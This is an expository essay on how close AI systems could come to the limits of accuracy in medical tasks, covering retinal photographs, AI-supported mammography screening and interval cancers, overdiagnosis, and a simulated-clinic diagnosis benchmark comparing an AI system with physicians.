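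Other work points to more than one source of information. In Poplin and colleagues' study, maps of the regions that most influenced the prediction mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes differences that people can measure. Women's photographs are brighter in green and blue, their optic discs are more oval, and one artery runs closer to the fovea. A simple formula based on such features had an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. The formula came from only 111 photographs, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 doesn't show how much of the signal is unexplained.

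The limit also depends on the patients and the imaging method. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 from photographs of the retina and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans, in a varied group of hospital patients.

Hidden signals can be weak. Poplin and colleagues also tried to predict who would have a heart attack or another serious cardiovascular event within five years, and the AUC was only 0.70. A heart attack, unlike sex, depends partly on what happens after the photograph is taken. But that may not explain the whole difference. Fewer than 500 events were available for training, compared with nearly 1.8 million photographs labelled by sex, so some of the error may be reducible.

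### What earlier mammograms show

In breast screening, radiologists examine x-rays, called mammograms, of women without symptoms and recall those whose images look suspicious. A Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women provides a suitable human level (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening found 73.8% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

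The correct answers come mostly from later evidence. Tissue samples show whether the recalled women have cancer, and some women with normal results develop symptoms of cancer before their next appointment. These later cases, called interval cancers, made up the other 26.2% in the Swedish group. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) gives a range of about 17 to 30% for most programmes that screen every two years.

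After an interval cancer is diagnosed, radiologists can re-examine the earlier mammogram to judge whether the cancer was already visible. One of the largest reviews, reported in *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, covered 1,012 cases from Spain. Panels of three radiologists first examined the screening image alone, then compared it with the image taken at diagnosis.

| Category | What the reviewers saw | Share of interval cancers |
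|---|---|---|
| Missed | A suspicious abnormality on the earlier image | 23.2% |
| Minimal signs | Something detectable but non-specific on the earlier image | 17.2% |
| True interval cancer | A normal or harmless-looking earlier image | 48.2% |
| Occult cancer | Nothing on the mammogram even at diagnosis | 11.3% |

Applying these shares to the Swedish figures gives a rough upper limit on what screening could find from signs that radiologists recognise. If screening also caught every missed cancer and every cancer with minimal signs, it would find 73.8% + 0.404 × 26.2%, or about 84%, of cancers.

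| Interval cancers caught at screening | Share of all cancers found at screening |
|---|---|
| None (two radiologists without AI) | 73.8% |
| All missed cancers | 79.9% |
| All missed cancers and all with minimal signs | 84.4% |
| All interval cancers | 100% |

Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer may judge a shadow suspicious when they would otherwise have ignored it. Houssami and Hunter cite a pilot study in which informed reviewers classified some cases as visible more often than reviewers who came across the same images during routine work. A study in Milan reduced this problem by mixing the earlier images of 130 interval cancers with normal mammograms. At least two of the three experts recalled the woman in 22% of cases, and only one did in another 24%. These shares are close to the Spanish ones, so hindsight is unlikely to explain most of the visible cancers. The Milan experts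 may still have recalled women more readily than they would in a clinic.

Catching every faint sign of cancer without raising more false alarms could be impossible. The Norwegian study *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* divides minimal signs into subtle findings, which would not necessarily justify a recall, and non-specific ones, which would not justify one at all. If healthy breasts often show the same signs, a system can't find all of these cancers without recalling many healthy women. The ceiling for a system limited to the signs radiologists know may therefore be below 84%.

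### Signals that radiologists can't see

The ceiling could also be well above 84%, because "not visible" is a radiologist's opinion. Eye doctors would have said that a patient's sex is not visible in a retinal photograph, but models can detect it. A model that learns from images labelled with later diagnoses might likewise find patterns in the tissue that no reviewer would mark.

Mirai, a model that Adam Yala and colleagues at MIT published in 2021, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammogram. An accurate prediction doesn't prove that a tumour was already in the image. The model may have recognised dense tissue, which raises the risk of cancer, or a small tumour that a radiologist had missed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could take mammograms that reviewers had classed as normal and check whether a model marks the exact place where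 a tumour later appeared.

Predicting cancer is also a different task from detecting it, because a risk score doesn't show a surgeon where to take a tissue sample. But a clinic could use the score to offer a high-risk woman an MRI scan or an earlier appointment. These would find some cancers sooner by providing new information, even if the original mammogram contained no sign of a tumour.

Some cancers leave visible signs on images taken before they are diagnosed. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* examined earlier images from 91 women whose cancers were found at the next screening. Tomosynthesis combines x-rays from several angles to show the breast in thin layers. Reviewers judged that 17 of the cancers had been missed, 28 had shown minimal signs, and 46 had shown nothing. A better reader could therefore have found up to half of these cancers one round earlier, though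 none of them were interval cancers.

### Better images, estimators and later growth

People do better with better equipment. Houssami and Hunter cite a British study in which taking two x-ray views of each breast instead of one was associated with 6.8 fewer interval cancers per 10,000 screenings. In part of the Netherlands, the change from film to digital images was associated with 3 fewer. The better images raised the ceiling, so these gains don't show that radiologists had overlooked anything in the old ones. The Milan result does suggest that they overlook things, though, because fresh readers recalled women whom the original readers had cleared.

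The standard estimators help little here. Only about 0.7% of the women had cancer, so a system that never recalled anyone would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. The Bayes error can be no higher than that, but that bound doesn't show how many cancers a system could find. Soft labels would also be misleading, because they register no uncertainty when every radiologist calls a mammogram normal, even if the woman has a cancer that none of them can see. A learning curve from models trained on later diagnoses would be more useful, though it could not determine the limit precisely.

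Later growth probably accounts for a large share of interval cancers. A Dutch review of 800 cases, which Houssami and Hunter summarise, separated cancers by when they appeared:

| Earlier image | Cancer appeared in first year | Cancer appeared in second year |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Minimal signs | 25.7% | 20.7% |
| Not visible | 43.1% | 60.2% |

One would expect this if many of the later cancers had been tiny or absent at screening. The interval between screenings also matters. Interval cancers made up 14.7% of cancers in an American study of yearly screening, but 32 to 38% in programmes that screened every three years. The definition of the task therefore changes the ceiling even if the images and readers stay the same.

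Two radiologists find 73.8% of cancers, and a machine using only signs that people can recognise could probably find about 6 to 15 percentage points more. The lower figure assumes that the machine adds only the cancers classed as missed. The higher figure is generous because it applies the Dutch first-year shares, in which 57% of cancers had visible signs, to every interval cancer. Signals that radiologists can't see could raise the gain, but it can't exceed 26 points, and the true maximum is lower because some cancers grew after screening. The 15-point estimate would be too low if a model could reliably locate tumours in images that reviewers had classed as normal, without more false alarms.

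### The Swedish trial

In the other half of the trial, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, 6.7 percentage points more than screening without it. The share of healthy women with a correct result was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain didn't come from recalling more of them. In women with extremely dense breasts, where tissue can hide a tumour, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

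The 80.5% looks as if AI had helped radiologists catch every cancer that the Spanish reviewers would have called missed. The interval cancers suggest a smaller gain. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, and together with the published rates they imply approximately these numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
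| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| All cancers | 355 | 420 |
| Share found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards as interval cancers. If the two groups had had the same total number of cancers per woman, the AI group's 82 interval cancers would mean that screening had found about 77% of its cancers. Roughly half of the 6.7-point gain in the share found therefore comes from the larger total.

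The rate of interval cancers fell by 12%. Catching every missed cancer should have cut the rate by about 23%, and also catching those with minimal signs should have cut it by about 40%. The fall was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so AI may have prevented no interval cancers or caught most of the visible ones. The trial measured radiologists working with AI, who may have dismissed some correct warnings, so the AI's own limit could be higher.

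### Overdiagnosis

If both groups had the same underlying rate, a difference as large as the 65 additional cancers in the AI group would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. AI may have found cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening or later, a possibility the tomosynthesis review raises. Some of the additional cancers may also be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime.

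Overdiagnosis makes detection figures look better. Suppose screening without AI had found 20 more cancers, all of them harmless. It would have found 282 of 375 cancers, or 75.2% instead of 73.8%, although no woman would have been better off and 20 would have faced needless treatment. The answer key records that a tumour is cancer but not whether it would have done harm, because once a tumour is removed, nobody can observe what it would have done if left untreated.

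Gommers and colleagues found that the higher detection rate held for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue. This doesn't settle the question, because harmless cancers hardly ever turn up between screenings, and so we can't tell from the share found at screening how many there were. Later screening rounds would be more informative. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, the women in its group should have fewer cancers in the following years, whereas the difference in totals should persist if the extra cancers were mostly harmless.

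Until then, interval cancers are the better measure of progress towards the ceiling, because a system can't lower their number by finding harmless tumours. Some signs are encouraging. With AI, 75 interval cancers were invasive, compared with 89 without it, and 38 were larger than 2 cm or had spread into nearby tissue such as the skin, compared with 48. The numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues report them only as descriptive results.

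### Physicians in a simulated clinic

Breast screening gives a fairly demanding human level, since two radiologists read each image with their usual equipment. The human level is much less clear in a Microsoft study of diagnosis published in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results:

| Cases | Microsoft's AI system | Physicians |
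|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask for everything else. A language model with access to the full case answers questions and supplies test results. If the original report doesn't mention a requested test, the model invents a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

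The answer key is the published diagnosis, which usually rests on much more evidence than the opening sentences contain. A system that orders the right tests can obtain that evidence, so chance should cause little of the error, and the ceiling is probably near 100%. Automatic grading may lower the ceiling slightly. Physicians who regraded 112 answers disagreed with the grader on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

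In this early version, 21 physicians in the United States and Britain averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. They worked alone and could not use search engines, partly because a search might have turned up the published case. They had no time limit, yet spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

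Some of these restrictions clearly mattered. In the 2026 results, access to references alone raised the physicians' score on the complex cases by 14 points. Consulting colleagues might have raised it further, since pooling doctors' diagnoses improved them considerably on the Human Diagnosis Project. Spending doesn't explain the gap, because the physicians' questions and tests cost an average of $2,963 per case, while one version of the AI system was right in 79.9% of cases at about $2,400 per case.

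The cases also favour a system with very broad knowledge. The journal selects them because they are difficult and instructive, and no single doctor can know every rare disease. None of the patients was healthy, so the test could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. The emergency cases are more representative, and on those the AI led by 33 points instead of 47.

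The gap was smaller still in a study of emergency diagnosis. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the researchers used records of real patients at a Boston hospital, from arrival to admission. The AI model, the doctors and the scoring all differed from those in Microsoft's study, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which conditions narrowed the gap.

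A score of 36% is a fair human level for a generalist who works alone with reference books, as a doctor in a remote clinic might, but not for a hospital, where specialists can work together on a difficult case for days. The original doctors and their colleagues diagnosed every case, but that can't serve as a human level either, because the journal is unlikely to have chosen cases that nobody had solved.

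On the complex cases, the AI's headroom over individual generalists is therefore between 47 points, the lead it has already shown, and 64 points, the distance from 36% to a perfect score. Its headroom over a team of specialists could be anywhere from almost nothing to large. A trial in which such teams work through the same cases with references would narrow that range. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to its system and physicians will independently assess the same patients.
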